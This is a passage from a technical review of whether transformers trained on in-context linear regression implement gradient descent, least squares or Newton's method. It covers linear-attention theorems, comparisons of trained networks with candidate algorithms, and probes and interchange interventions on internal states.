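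The second part of the proof shows that replacing the ridge solution by $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$ changes the loss only by a constant. It relies on two symmetries. Flipping the signs of $w$ and the noise flips the sign of every target, and the flipped values are equally likely, so many terms average to zero. Rotating all the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the remaining averages are the same in every direction. Minimising the loss therefore brings the layer as close to ridge regression as it can get, which is the gradient step.

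Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allow the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. If the input covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ and there is no noise, one preconditioned gradient step reaches the global minimum. Its matrix stretches direction $i$ by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

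With ten examples and variances of 4 and 1, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63, whereas the inverse covariance would give 0.25 and 1. The sum in the denominator shortens the step, but less so as $n$ grows. Mahankali and colleagues obtain the inverse covariance, up to a constant, because they assume that $w$ varies less in directions where the inputs vary more.

### Whether training gets there

The layer's answer contains products of its weights, so the loss is not convex and training could stall before reaching the minimum. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that, under certain conditions, training does not stall. The theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss over infinitely many noiseless prompts.

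The proof also requires special starting weights. In ten dimensions, 121 of the numbers in the layer's combined weight matrices affect the answer. Twenty of these start at exactly zero, and gradient flow never moves them. They would let the layer use other quantities, such as the squares of the targets. They are also zero at the minimum, so training starts with part of the solution already in place. The other weights can start from a random matrix of a particular form, as long as they are small enough. The proof does not cover other starting points, including the independent random weights that people normally use.

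### The trained predictor in ten dimensions

After training on prompts with $N$ examples and input covariance $\Lambda$, the layer answers a prompt with $M$ examples by

$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\Bigl(\Lambda+\tfrac1N\Lambda+\tfrac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\tfrac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_ix_i\Bigr),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances. The division by $M$ is part of the architecture, which avoids the difficulty that Shen and colleagues raised about weights that depend on the prompt's length.

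Suppose the inputs have ten uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and each training prompt has ten examples. Then $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix, its trace is 10, and the matrix in the first bracket is $(1+0.1+1)I=2.1\,I$. The theorem predicts one gradient step on the averaged loss with a learning rate of $1/2.1$, or about 0.476.

A learning rate of 1 might seem more natural, since with unlimited examples it would recover $w$ exactly. With only ten examples it does badly. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, gives a short derivation of the one-layer result from which the expected squared error at learning rate $a$ follows:

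$$d\Bigl(1-2a+a^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n}\Bigr).$$

A rate of 1 gives an error of 11 in this case, which is worse than the error of 10 from always answering zero. The best rate, 0.476, gives 5.2. Least squares makes no error, because ten noiseless examples determine a ten-dimensional $w$.

This rate depends on the length of the training prompts, and the layer keeps it when later prompts are longer. Even with a million examples in the prompt, the layer's answer would be about 48 percent of the correct one.

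For prompts like datasets A and B, with two dimensions and two examples, the best rate is 0.4. A layer at the minimum would therefore output 1 on dataset B, whereas a rate of 2 gives 5.

### A change in the inputs

If every input in a test prompt, including the query, is twice as large as in training and $w$ stays the same, the correct answer doubles. The layer's answer becomes eight times as large, because its formula multiplies the targets, the example inputs and the query, all of which double. In the ten-dimensional case, the average answer rises from 0.48 to 1.90 times the correct one. The expected squared error, as a multiple of the error from always answering zero, rises from 0.52 to 4.8.

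Least squares finds the same $w$ at any input scale. Because the layer fails when the scale changes, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* concludes that it does not run least squares, even where the predictions look similar. The layer could still be running a gradient step, because any gradient step with a fixed learning rate would fail in the same way. Someone running gradient descent would choose a smaller rate for larger inputs, but the layer's rate is fixed in its weights.

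A change in the direction of greatest input variance can reduce accuracy as much as a change of scale. When a layer is trained on ten examples with input variances of 4 and 1, its estimates average 82 percent of the first coefficient of $w$ and 63 percent of the second. If the two variances swap at test time, the estimates average 20 percent of the first and 250 percent of the second.

Training on many different covariances does not solve the problem. Another theorem in the same work shows that when each training prompt has newly drawn variances, gradient flow still converges, but to a single compromise matrix. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the prompts are very long, this matrix is one third of the identity, so the layer is correct only in directions whose variance is 3. Larger softmax transformers were more robust in the work's experiments, so the failure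 is at least partly due to using a single linear layer.

Other changes do little harm when prompts are long. If the targets are noisy or nonlinear, the layer approximates the best linear fit. It also predicts well when queries come from a different distribution, provided the example inputs have the same covariance as in training.

### Whether one fixed step deserves the name

One layer of linear attention can implement few algorithms other than a gradient step. It cannot compute ridge regression or least squares, so the theorems cannot show that training would still produce a gradient step if the layer could compute either of them. The best evidence for this objection comes from Mahankali and colleagues, whose Theorem 3 replaces the linear targets with nonlinear ones, which can come from a random neural network of any depth. If rotations and sign changes leave the distribution of target functions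 unchanged, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression, possibly with a different learning rate. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complex structure in the targets.

The learning rate can even be zero. If the targets are $s(w\cdot x)^2$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, no linear function of the query helps to predict them, and the best layer outputs zero for every prompt. This still counts as a gradient step under the theorem, although the layer has not learned to optimise in any ordinary sense.

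The layer can also be described more simply, as regression with an input covariance assumed in advance. The average of $y_ix_i$ estimates $\Lambda w$, and multiplying it by approximately $\Lambda^{-1}$ gives an estimate of $w$. This description explains why the layer fails when the covariance changes. The layer never has to compute the error of a current model, because its starting model is zero. Since a preconditioner can be any matrix, every predictor that multiplies $\sum_i y_ix_i$ by a fixed matrix counts as a preconditioned gradient step.

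One argument for the name is that the layer could have had other settings, such as ones that stretch some directions more than others or use the squared targets. The theorems rule these out. In the ten-dimensional case, the minimum determines all 121 numbers that matter, apart from one scale factor that can move between the two weight matrices. Mahankali and colleagues also defend studying small models, arguing that a large language model has to perform many tasks at once, so its capacity for each may be limited.

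"One gradient step" accurately describes the layer's arithmetic on every prompt. Several other descriptions are also accurate, so the theorems are weak evidence that training favours gradient descent. Stronger evidence would have to come from networks that could run the rival algorithms as well as gradient descent.

### More than one layer

Deeper networks can implement more algorithms, but the theorems about them are weaker. Ahn and colleagues fix all the weights in each layer except one $d\times d$ matrix. With this restriction, the network runs preconditioned gradient descent, one step per layer, whatever values the free matrices take, so training determines only the preconditioners.

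For two such layers with symmetric matrices and standard normal inputs, Ahn and colleagues prove that at least one global minimum has diagonal matrices, so each coordinate has its own step size. For any number of layers, they show that the gradient of the loss can be made arbitrarily small with every matrix a multiple of the inverse covariance. This does not locate the minimum, because the loss can also be nearly flat elsewhere. A similar result for layers with a second free matrix leads to the GD++ variant of von Oswald and colleagues when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

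Their experiments suggest that the nearly flat points are minima. They trained three-layer linear networks on five-dimensional inputs with unequal variances, five times for each of the two restrictions. The trained matrices approached multiples of the inverse covariance, and the loss fell almost to zero. These networks had the same restrictions as those in the theorems, so here too training could not have produced a very different algorithm.

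Ott found that even this pattern can fail. He studied two layers that share a free matrix, with two-dimensional standard normal inputs. With fewer than 15 examples, the best matrix is a multiple of the identity. With 15 or more, it also has a skew-symmetric part, so it rotates the gradient as well as rescaling it. This differs from the plain gradient descent one would expect by extrapolating from the one-layer theorem. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating left or right works equally well and there are two global minima.

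### Softmax attention and classification

Ahn and colleagues took a first step beyond linear attention by applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the match between query and key. Under an extra restriction on the weights, the best matrices have the same form as for linear attention, but similar weights do not guarantee the same algorithm when the architecture differs. Unlike the linear layer, the ReLU layer ignores every example whose input lies on the same side as the query.

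Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, turn to softmax attention and to classification, which is closer to what language models do when they choose the next word. They begin with linear attention. A classifier with zero weights gives each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, and one gradient step on the usual classification loss gives the classes the scores

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

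where $y_i$ is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $1/C$ terms add the same amount to every score, which does not affect the final probabilities. This is the regression formula with labels in place of numbers, so a linear attention layer can compute it.

Softmax attention replaces the dot product with an exponential function of it. For input vectors of length 1, this function equals a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off with distance, up to a constant factor. The layer then takes a gradient step in the space of functions that the kernel defines. Softmax also divides by the sum of the similarities, and Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context.

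However, that learning rate depends on the query, whereas an ordinary gradient step produces one model for all queries. The layer can be described at least as naturally as computing a weighted vote in which the examples nearest to the query count most. The division affects the confidence of the prediction but not the predicted class.

These results are constructions and include no theorem about the minimum of the loss. The evidence about training comes from experiments, mainly with five classes, five dimensions and 100 examples per prompt. After a search to fit its two constants, the proposed algorithm had almost the same loss as a trained softmax layer on 512 prompts and gave almost the same probability to the correct class. But some trained layers used the opposite strategy, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels.

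The extension drops linear attention and regression but keeps many of the other assumptions. The network still has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part, and each input still shares a position with its label. The softmax result also requires inputs of length 1 and a classifier that starts from zero.

### Predictions to check on trained networks

At its minimum, a linear layer that meets the assumptions must compute the predictor above. An experiment on such a layer therefore tests whether ordinary training, with finite data and ordinary starting weights, reaches the minimum. In any other network, the same measurements test whether the result carries over. For ten uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and noiseless targets, the theorems make four predictions:

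- The learning rate should be 0.476 after training on prompts with 10 examples, 0.645 with 20 and 0.901 with 100. It should not change when the test prompts are longer.
- In the combined weight matrices, the block that compares the query with the example inputs should be a multiple of the identity. The twenty numbers that bring in other quantities should be zero.
- Doubling every input while keeping $w$ the same should multiply the answer by eight.
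- Raising one target should change the answer by an amount that depends only on that example's input, the query and the number of examples.

The last prediction distinguishes the layer from least squares without rescaling the inputs. In the two-dimensional version, raising the second target of dataset B by 1 should raise the layer's answer by 0.2, whatever the first input is. The least-squares answer rises by 1 if the first input is $(1,0)$, as in dataset B, but by only 0.5 if it is $(1,-1)$.

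## Comparing trained networks with candidate algorithms

The theorems about training mostly cover a single layer of linear attention, which can run few algorithms besides a gradient step. To study larger networks, researchers train them on regression prompts and compare their behaviour with that of the candidate algorithms.

### An error close to that of least squares

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) trained a softmax transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights on noiseless linear regression prompts with 20-dimensional, normally distributed inputs. It trained for 500,000 steps, using 64 new prompts at each step. The paper divides squared error by 20, so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares makes no error in either case.

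This result suggests that the network had not simply memorised the 32 million hidden vectors it saw during training. Garg and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of those vectors for each new prompt would give an error of about 0.2, which is higher than the network's. The result also rules out a single gradient step with a fixed learning rate. One of their baselines averages $y_ix_i$ over the examples, which is one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1, and its error was far higher than the network's. Even the best fixed rate for 40 examples leaves an error of 0.34, by the error formula for a single step.

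The network could be running least squares, many steps of gradient descent or Newton's method, because with 20 or more noiseless examples they all approach the same exact answer. They also agree when there are too few examples to determine $w$. Least squares with a pseudo-inverse then gives the shortest vector that fits the examples, and gradient descent from zero converges to the same vector because each step only adds multiples of the example inputs. A low error therefore shows that the network solves the problem, but not which algorithm it uses.

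### One linear layer against one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues compared two linear attention layers on more than their errors. They trained the first to predict a query's target from a prompt of ten examples. The inputs had ten dimensions, with each entry drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and the targets had no noise. The second layer had the weights of Proposition 1, which make it take one gradient step from zero. They chose its learning rate by searching for the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

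They then gave both layers 10,000 validation tasks and measured the distance between the two predictions. They also compared the layers' sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query input. For a linear layer, the sensitivity is in effect the $w$ it has learned from the prompt. For a layer that takes the single gradient step on dataset B, it would be $(7,5)$. The cosine similarity of two sensitivities is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the distance between them also reflects any difference in length.

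Over five training runs with different random seeds, the trained and constructed layers had the same loss and agreed almost perfectly on all three measures. To compare the weights directly, Von Oswald and colleagues corrected for the scale factor that can move between the layer's two matrix products, then averaged the trained products with the constructed ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the other two, whereas averaging two networks that arrange the same computation differently usually produces a worse network.

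The most informative comparisons used prompts unlike those in training. When the inputs became larger, the trained layer's loss rose just as the gradient step's did. This shared failure is better evidence than a shared success, because least squares and most other good methods would not fail on those inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, although they had trained it for a single use. After they reduced both the layer's update and the gradient step to 75 percent of their size, the repeated layer lowered the loss exactly as repeated gradient steps did.

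These experiments show that ordinary training can reach the minimum the theorems describe, even with uniform inputs and ordinary random starting weights, which the theorems do not cover.

### Deeper networks and GD++

The trained two-layer networks did better than two steps of gradient descent, so not every layer was taking one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues also studied a looped network, which applies the same layer twice. Early in training, it agreed well with two steps of gradient descent, but the agreement weakened as its loss fell below that of the two steps.

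GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer to even out the eigenvalues of $S$, restored the agreement. For the looped network, GD++ needed only one extra number, $\gamma$, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the loss unchanged.

To match a network with five separate layers, GD++ needed a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. It then matched the network almost perfectly on prompts like those in training, but less well on prompts far from them. The simple rescaling that had made it possible to average the weights worked only for some seeds. To keep training stable, von Oswald and colleagues also clipped every entry of the vectors to between $-10$ and 10 after each layer, both in the network and in GD++. Clipping limits the loss on large inputs, so it accounts for some of the similarity between the network and GD++ on those inputs.

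Standard components made the match worse. A layer with one softmax head could not reach the loss of a gradient step. Adding a second head helped a lot, and the trained weights of the two heads largely cancelled as the proposed repair for softmax requires, but the match with gradient descent was still imperfect. Layer normalisation reduced accuracy and agreement. When inputs and targets stood at separate positions, a two-layer network with softmax in its first layer matched one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times as long. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the next position, as expected if that layer was copying each target next to its input.

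According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether findings from such simplified settings carry over to standard transformers, which have a different architecture.

### How much a good fit is worth

Von Oswald and colleagues needed GD++ because plain gradient descent did not fit the deeper networks. Revising a candidate this way is normal science, but each new adjustable number makes the candidate easier to fit and harder to refute. For example, a preconditioned step with two free entries could match the least squares answers on both datasets A and B.

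To reduce the risk, they chose the learning rates and the values of $\gamma$ to lower the regression loss rather than to imitate the network, so the procedure did not build in the agreement. They also tested the agreement on tasks they had not used to choose those values.

The looped networks allowed a third check. Von Oswald and colleagues calculated the $\gamma$ that would most even out the eigenvalues of $S$ in the regression tasks. They then extracted $\gamma$ from the trained weights and found 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. The calculated values were close but slightly larger. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the calculation could have given quite different numbers.

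Testing on held-out tasks mainly guards against overfitting, which was never a serious danger with ten adjustable parameters and thousands of tasks. It guards less well against a candidate flexible enough to match any network that is good at the task. The five-layer network and its version of GD++ both had a loss close to zero, so both gave nearly the correct answer, as least squares would have. A more demanding test would set all the parameters using one kind of prompt and then, without changing them, predict the network's answers on another kind, where the competing algorithms give different answers. It would also give those algorithms as many adjustable parameters as the favoured candidate.

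### Progress from layer to layer

Comparing final answers is an especially poor way to distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method. Starting from $M_0=cI$, $k$ stages of Newton's iteration give the same $w$ as $2^k$ gradient steps from zero with step size $c$ on the summed squared error. On dataset B with $c=\tfrac12$, the predictions after one to four Newton stages are 2.00, 2.44, 2.77 and 2.96. Gradient descent gives the same predictions after 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The two methods differ only in how fast they converge, so a test has to follow the network's progress from layer to layer.

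Fu and colleagues did this with the type of transformer that Garg and colleagues had used. They trained a separate output layer for each depth to get a prediction from every layer. They compared each layer with each algorithm after different numbers of steps, using two similarity measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the network's errors and the algorithm's along the prompt. For the second, they collected the network's predictions on many queries with the same examples, fitted a weight vector to those predictions, and compared it with the algorithm's vector.

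Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations. Each iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the prediction, so that number grew about eightfold with each middle layer. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

Correlated inputs provide a second test because they raise the condition number of $S$. The table shows the work needed to reduce the error in the slowest direction by a factor of 1,000 when $c$ is one divided by the largest eigenvalue.

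| Condition number | Gradient steps | Newton stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 7 |
| 100 | 688 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6,905 | 13 |

Fu and colleagues drew a new input covariance for each prompt, so the network had to use the examples to correct for the correlations. It converged about as fast as it did on uncorrelated inputs. Newton's method also keeps its speed on correlated inputs, while plain gradient descent slows down. If all prompts had shared the same covariance, the test would not have ruled out preconditioned gradient descent, because training could have stored a suitable preconditioning matrix in the weights.

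These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. But von Oswald and colleagues had already dropped it as an explanation of deeper linear networks, so the remaining disagreement is between Newton's method and modified forms of gradient descent. These are hard to distinguish clearly, because Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration and converge at a similar rate. Fu and colleagues cite this finding as support for their view, since their main claim is about the rate of convergence.

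Fu and colleagues prove by construction that a transformer can run one Newton iteration per layer, with a constant number of extra layers before and after. Each layer of the trained network advances by three iterations, so the proof does not explain how the trained network works. The close match also covers only about layers 3 to 8. Later layers improve more slowly, and Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to refine them because the remaining error is already tiny.

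### Noise and the variety of training tasks

Noise in the targets helps distinguish least squares from ridge regression. With $n$ examples, standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, least squares has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ when $n$ is larger than $d+1$. For 20 dimensions and a noise variance of 1, this error is about 1 with 40 examples but 20 with 22 examples, which is no better than always predicting zero. Ridge regression avoids this large error by shrinking its estimate when the examples are unreliable. A useful experiment therefore includes prompts with only slightly more examples than dimensions.

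Akyürek and colleagues found that their networks' predictions best matched those of gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, depending on the noise and the networks' depth. Very wide and deep networks approached the Bayesian answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes from work on in-context learning that the training distribution shapes the learned algorithm.

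The number of different training tasks matters too. Suppose every training prompt uses a hidden vector from a fixed list of 10,000, with no noise. The best strategy on those prompts is Bayesian averaging over the list, which here means finding the vector that fits the examples. One example is normally enough to identify it. This strategy would do badly on a new hidden vector, because even the closest vector on the list would give an error of about 0.5.

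Garg and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 vectors and found that its error on new vectors was about as low as before. It had learned a general method, although looking up the vector would have given a lower training loss. So training does not always produce the strategy that scores best on the training distribution.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* reports that networks trained on a small number of tasks behave like the average over those tasks and fail on new ones, while networks trained on more than a certain number behave like ridge regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reports that, for intermediate numbers of tasks, a network can first behave like ridge regression and then specialise in its training tasks as training continues. Anyone claiming that such a network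 implements a particular algorithm therefore has to state how many tasks it was trained on and for how long.

### Inputs outside the training data

Least squares works equally well in every direction, so the accuracy of a network that runs it should not depend on which directions its training inputs covered. In the workshop paper *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested this by training a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs drawn only from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then evaluated it on inputs from that subspace, from the ten perpendicular dimensions, and from the full space.

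The network did well inside the training subspace and badly outside it. When Hill and colleagues gradually mixed perpendicular components into the inputs, the error rose gradually. The network might have been running least squares on the components inside the subspace and ignoring the perpendicular ones, so they compared it with least squares on the projected inputs. The network's errors did not match that either. Restricting the hidden vectors, rather than the inputs, to a subspace gave similar results.

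Hill and colleagues also examined the network's activations just before the output. For prompts like those used in training, most of the variation lay along two directions that were nearly the same for every prompt. They used these directions to define a region that should contain the activations for 95 percent of such prompts. It contained those for 94 percent of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19 percent of those from the perpendicular subspace. A network trained on the full space had no such gap. Activations outside the region are a useful warning that the network may fail on a prompt, but they do not identify the algorithm.

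The experiment by Hill and colleagues refutes the claim that the network runs least squares on arbitrary inputs, but not the narrower claim that it does so on inputs from the training subspace. Their conclusion that neither least squares nor gradient descent nor similar rules can explain how the networks generalise is therefore too broad. The training inputs had no components in the other ten dimensions, so the network could not learn how to process them. If the first layer turned those components into arbitrary numbers and later layers ran least squares on the result, the network would fail in much the same way. A network running preconditioned gradient descent would also be expected to fail, because nothing in training determines the preconditioner in directions absent from the training inputs.

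Earlier results were more favourable, but they involved milder shifts. Garg and colleagues reported that their network coped fairly well with several shifts, such as when the examples and the query came from different regions of the input space. This may be because their training inputs had already covered all 20 dimensions. Hill and colleagues instead attribute the success to the shift occurring within the prompt rather than between training and testing, but Garg and colleagues tested both kinds. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) likewise found that, under mild shifts, transformers approximated least squares and ridge regression better than its baselines did.

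Even inside the training subspace, the network's error was several orders of magnitude above that of least squares once there were enough examples to determine the answer. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar limit in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, where the mean squared error of their transformers levelled off at $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple algorithms such as gradient descent. They also found that transformers had trouble learning even to multiply numbers precisely. Low precision counts equally against every exact algorithm, so it does not favour one candidate over another. But a claim that a network implements an algorithm cannot reasonably state a tolerance tighter than the network's error, and the claim that these networks run least squares is false if it states no tolerance.

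### Different runs of the same network

Katsuyuki Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* gives a reason to doubt the assumption, made in most of these comparisons, that a trained architecture has one algorithm to discover. Besides the construction that uses layer normalisation to divide by the input variance $V$, the paper includes ten training runs of a network of the same small size, each with different data and starting weights. Each prompt had 50 examples, and the training target was the least squares prediction itself. A penalty on the input and output weights pushed unnecessary ones towards zero.

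If a trained network uses the construction, its second layer should normalise by a factor proportional to $1/V$. Hagiwara computed the correlation between this factor and $1/V$ over 1,000 new prompts for each run. It was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. The run with the lowest test error, 0.00063, had a correlation of 0.51, and another accurate run, with an error of 0.00074, had a correlation of 0.10. Hagiwara concludes that there may be different types of solver for the same network.

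In one of the two runs with a high correlation, Hagiwara found that a single entry of the final activations had almost exactly the form of the least squares formula, with the sign reversed as in the construction. Its correlation with the least squares answer was $-0.994$. The match was still incomplete, because other entries also contributed to the output and seemed to correct the remaining error. Studying only that run in detail would have suggested that the construction explains the network, but most of the other runs showed little sign of it.

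The low correlations do not show what the other runs do instead. Division may not be necessary at this level of accuracy. With 50 standard normal inputs, $V$ is usually between about 0.8 and 1.2. Taking $t$ gradient steps of size 1 multiplies the gap between the estimated slope and the least squares slope by $(1-V)^t$. The expected squared difference between the predictions is about 0.04 after one step, 0.005 after two and 0.001 after three. The ten runs had errors between 0.0006 and 0.0027, so a few rounds of multiplication and addition might come close enough.

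Hagiwara notes that the network may be too shallow for this, since a construction for two gradient steps takes three layers, but a shallower construction might still exist. Hagiwara leaves a detailed comparison with gradient descent to future work. Prompts whose input variances differ widely would be a better test, because a fixed number of multiplications would then give much larger errors than division.

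Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer from five seeds, and all five runs reached the same solution, as expected for a layer whose best weights are unique apart from scale. Hagiwara's network adds only one layer, a second head and layer normalisation, but its runs appear to differ from one another.

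## Probes and interventions on internal states

Hagiwara's ten runs had similar errors but apparently different internals, so comparing outputs can miss differences that matter to whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers therefore also examine activations, either by training a probe to read a quantity from them or by changing one during inference and seeing how the output changes.

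### Reading the quantities that a regression algorithm needs

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on four-dimensional regression, then probed it for two vectors. The first, which they call the moment vector, is the sum of targets times inputs, $X^\top y=\sum_i y_ix_i$. The second is the least squares weight vector. On dataset B these are $(7,5)$ and $(2,3)$, the vectors that a single gradient step and least squares would store.

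Their probe averages the activations over all positions in the prompt, with learned weights that are the same for every prompt. It then passes this average through a linear layer or a small two-layer network. They trained a separate probe for each quantity, transformer layer and number of examples.

The probes could read the moment vector from around layer 7 and the least squares weights from around layer 12, but could read neither at the input layer. With few examples, they drew mainly on the position of the latest target, where one would expect a running result. The two-layer probe did better than the linear one, which suggests that the network, unlike the hand-built constructions, does not store these vectors as plain lists of numbers.

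The order fits least squares and its rivals, Newton's method and gradient descent from zero, because all three use the moment vector. Least squares needs it before multiplying by the inverse of $X^\top X$. The result is mainly evidence against a network that stops after one step, since such a network would not need to compute the least squares weights.

The moment vector and the least squares weights are also hard to tell apart when there are many examples. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, standard normal inputs and hidden vectors, and no noise, the moment vector alone explains a share $n/(n+d+1)$ of the variance of the least squares weights, provided $n$ is at least $d$. For 40 examples in four dimensions, this is 89 percent. A probe could seem to find the least squares weights in a network that contains only the moment vector, unless the probe's error is well below the remaining 11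 percent. The gap between layers 7 and 12 suggests that the probes of Akyürek and colleagues did distinguish the two, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Controls for powerful probes

A powerful probe may calculate the quantity itself. A prompt contains everything needed to work out the least squares weights, so a large enough probe could learn to do regression from the prompt alone. The probe of Akyürek and colleagues is less able to do this because it averages over positions before its nonlinear step, so it can only combine examples that the network has already brought together.

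They also trained a second transformer on prompts whose hidden vector was always $(1,1,1,1)$. This network could answer correctly by adding up the entries of the query, without learning anything from the examples. When they gave it prompts with random hidden vectors, probes were much worse at recovering the moment vector from its activations. So not every trained transformer of this kind would produce the original result.

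Even with this control, a probe may do better on the first network partly because that network has to keep information about the targets, which the probe can use to do the calculation itself. The second network doesn't need to keep that information. Other controls apply the same probe to the raw input or to an untrained network, or train it on random labels. If the probe succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

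Even a perfect control cannot show that the network uses the quantity the probe finds. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a quantity computed in an early layer stays in the activations unless a later layer removes it. A network that runs least squares on dataset B could compute $(7,5)$ in an early layer, turn it into $(2,3)$, and still carry $(7,5)$ to the end. A probe in the last layer would then find $(7,5)$, the gradient step's vector, even though the network used least squares to answer 3. A failed probe does not rule out the gradient step either, because the layer in Proposition 1 runs it without ever storing $(7,5)$.

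### Removing or replacing a state

In ablation, the simplest intervention, a researcher sets an activation to zero, or to a typical value, and lets the run continue. If the answer gets worse, the network needed that activation on that input. Ablation can show where a vector is stored but is a poor way to determine which vector it is. On dataset B, setting the stored vector to zero gives a prediction of 0 whether the vector was $(7,5)$ or $(2,3)$.

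Activation patching uses two runs, one on a clean input and one on a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. The researcher copies one component's activation from one run into the other. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the version that copies from the clean run into the corrupted one. It gives component $k$ the score

$$\Delta_F(k)=F\bigl(x_{\text{corr}}\ \text{with}\ a_k^{\text{clean}}\bigr)-F(x_{\text{corr}}),$$

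where $F$ measures how strongly the network favours the clean answer. A high score means that the component's information is sufficient to restore that answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. Copying in the opposite direction tests necessity, because it shows whether the clean run can do without the component's normal state.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose that two components hold the same information and the network needs only one of them. Corrupting one has no effect, so neither seems necessary, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the right answer. If the network instead needs two different components at once, corrupting either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Lan and colleagues therefore want a proposed circuit, a set of components said to produce some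 behaviour, to score highly and also to match the full network less well when any member is removed.

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a more exact prediction. The researcher replaces one of the network's internal states with the corresponding state from another input, works out what the candidate algorithm would output after the same replacement, and checks whether the network's output matches.

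### An interchange on datasets A and B

Suppose a researcher believes that an activation holds the result of the fitting step, and that the network then takes its dot product with the query $(0,1)$. Under the gradient-step hypothesis, this activation is $(2,3)$ for A and $(7,5)$ for B, while under least squares it is $(2,3)$ for both. If the researcher copies the activation from B into a run on A, the prediction should change from 3 to 5 under the gradient-step hypothesis and stay at 3 under least squares.

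A prediction that stays at 3 is weak evidence for least squares, because it would also stay at 3 if the network ignored this activation. A third dataset, C, distinguishes these two cases. It has the same perpendicular inputs as A, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with targets 7 and 5, so both algorithms store $(7,5)$. Inserting C's state into the run on A should change the prediction to 5 under either hypothesis.

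| Run on | Stored state from | One gradient step | Least squares | Unused activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A | C | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The activation might also hold only the answer. All three datasets have the same query, so copying the number 5 from B would have the same effect as copying $(7,5)$. Changing the query in the run on A to $(1,0)$ distinguishes the two possibilities. The output should then be 7 if the copied activation holds the vector, but still 5 if it holds only the answer.

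For these two algorithms, the network's ordinary answer on B is already informative. The interchange adds evidence about where the network stores the result and how it uses it. It could be more useful for distinguishing gradient descent from Newton's method, since the two end up with nearly the same answers. Newton's method needs the matrix $M_k$, which depends on the example inputs but not on the targets, and plain gradient descent has no such matrix. If a researcher found a state that seemed to be $M_k$, moving it between two prompts with the same inputs and different targets should change nothing. Moving it between prompts with different inputs should change the prediction by an amount that the algorithm specifies.

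### Testing a whole hypothesis

Causal abstraction extends interchange interventions to a complete algorithm. It represents the network and the algorithm each as a graph of variables that affect one another, and it requires a map from parts of the network to variables of the algorithm. The algorithm is a valid abstraction of the network if an intervention on the network has the same effect, after translation by the map, as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchanges after which the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts.

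Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which differences between inputs don't matter. It replaces an activation with one from another input that, under the hypothesis, gives the same intermediate value. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Under the gradient step hypothesis, the stored states from datasets B and C are interchangeable because both datasets give $(7,5)$, while under the least squares hypothesis, the states from A and B are interchangeable. In a network that takes the gradient step, moving the state from A into a run on B changes the answer from 5 to 3, so the least squares hypothesis fails.

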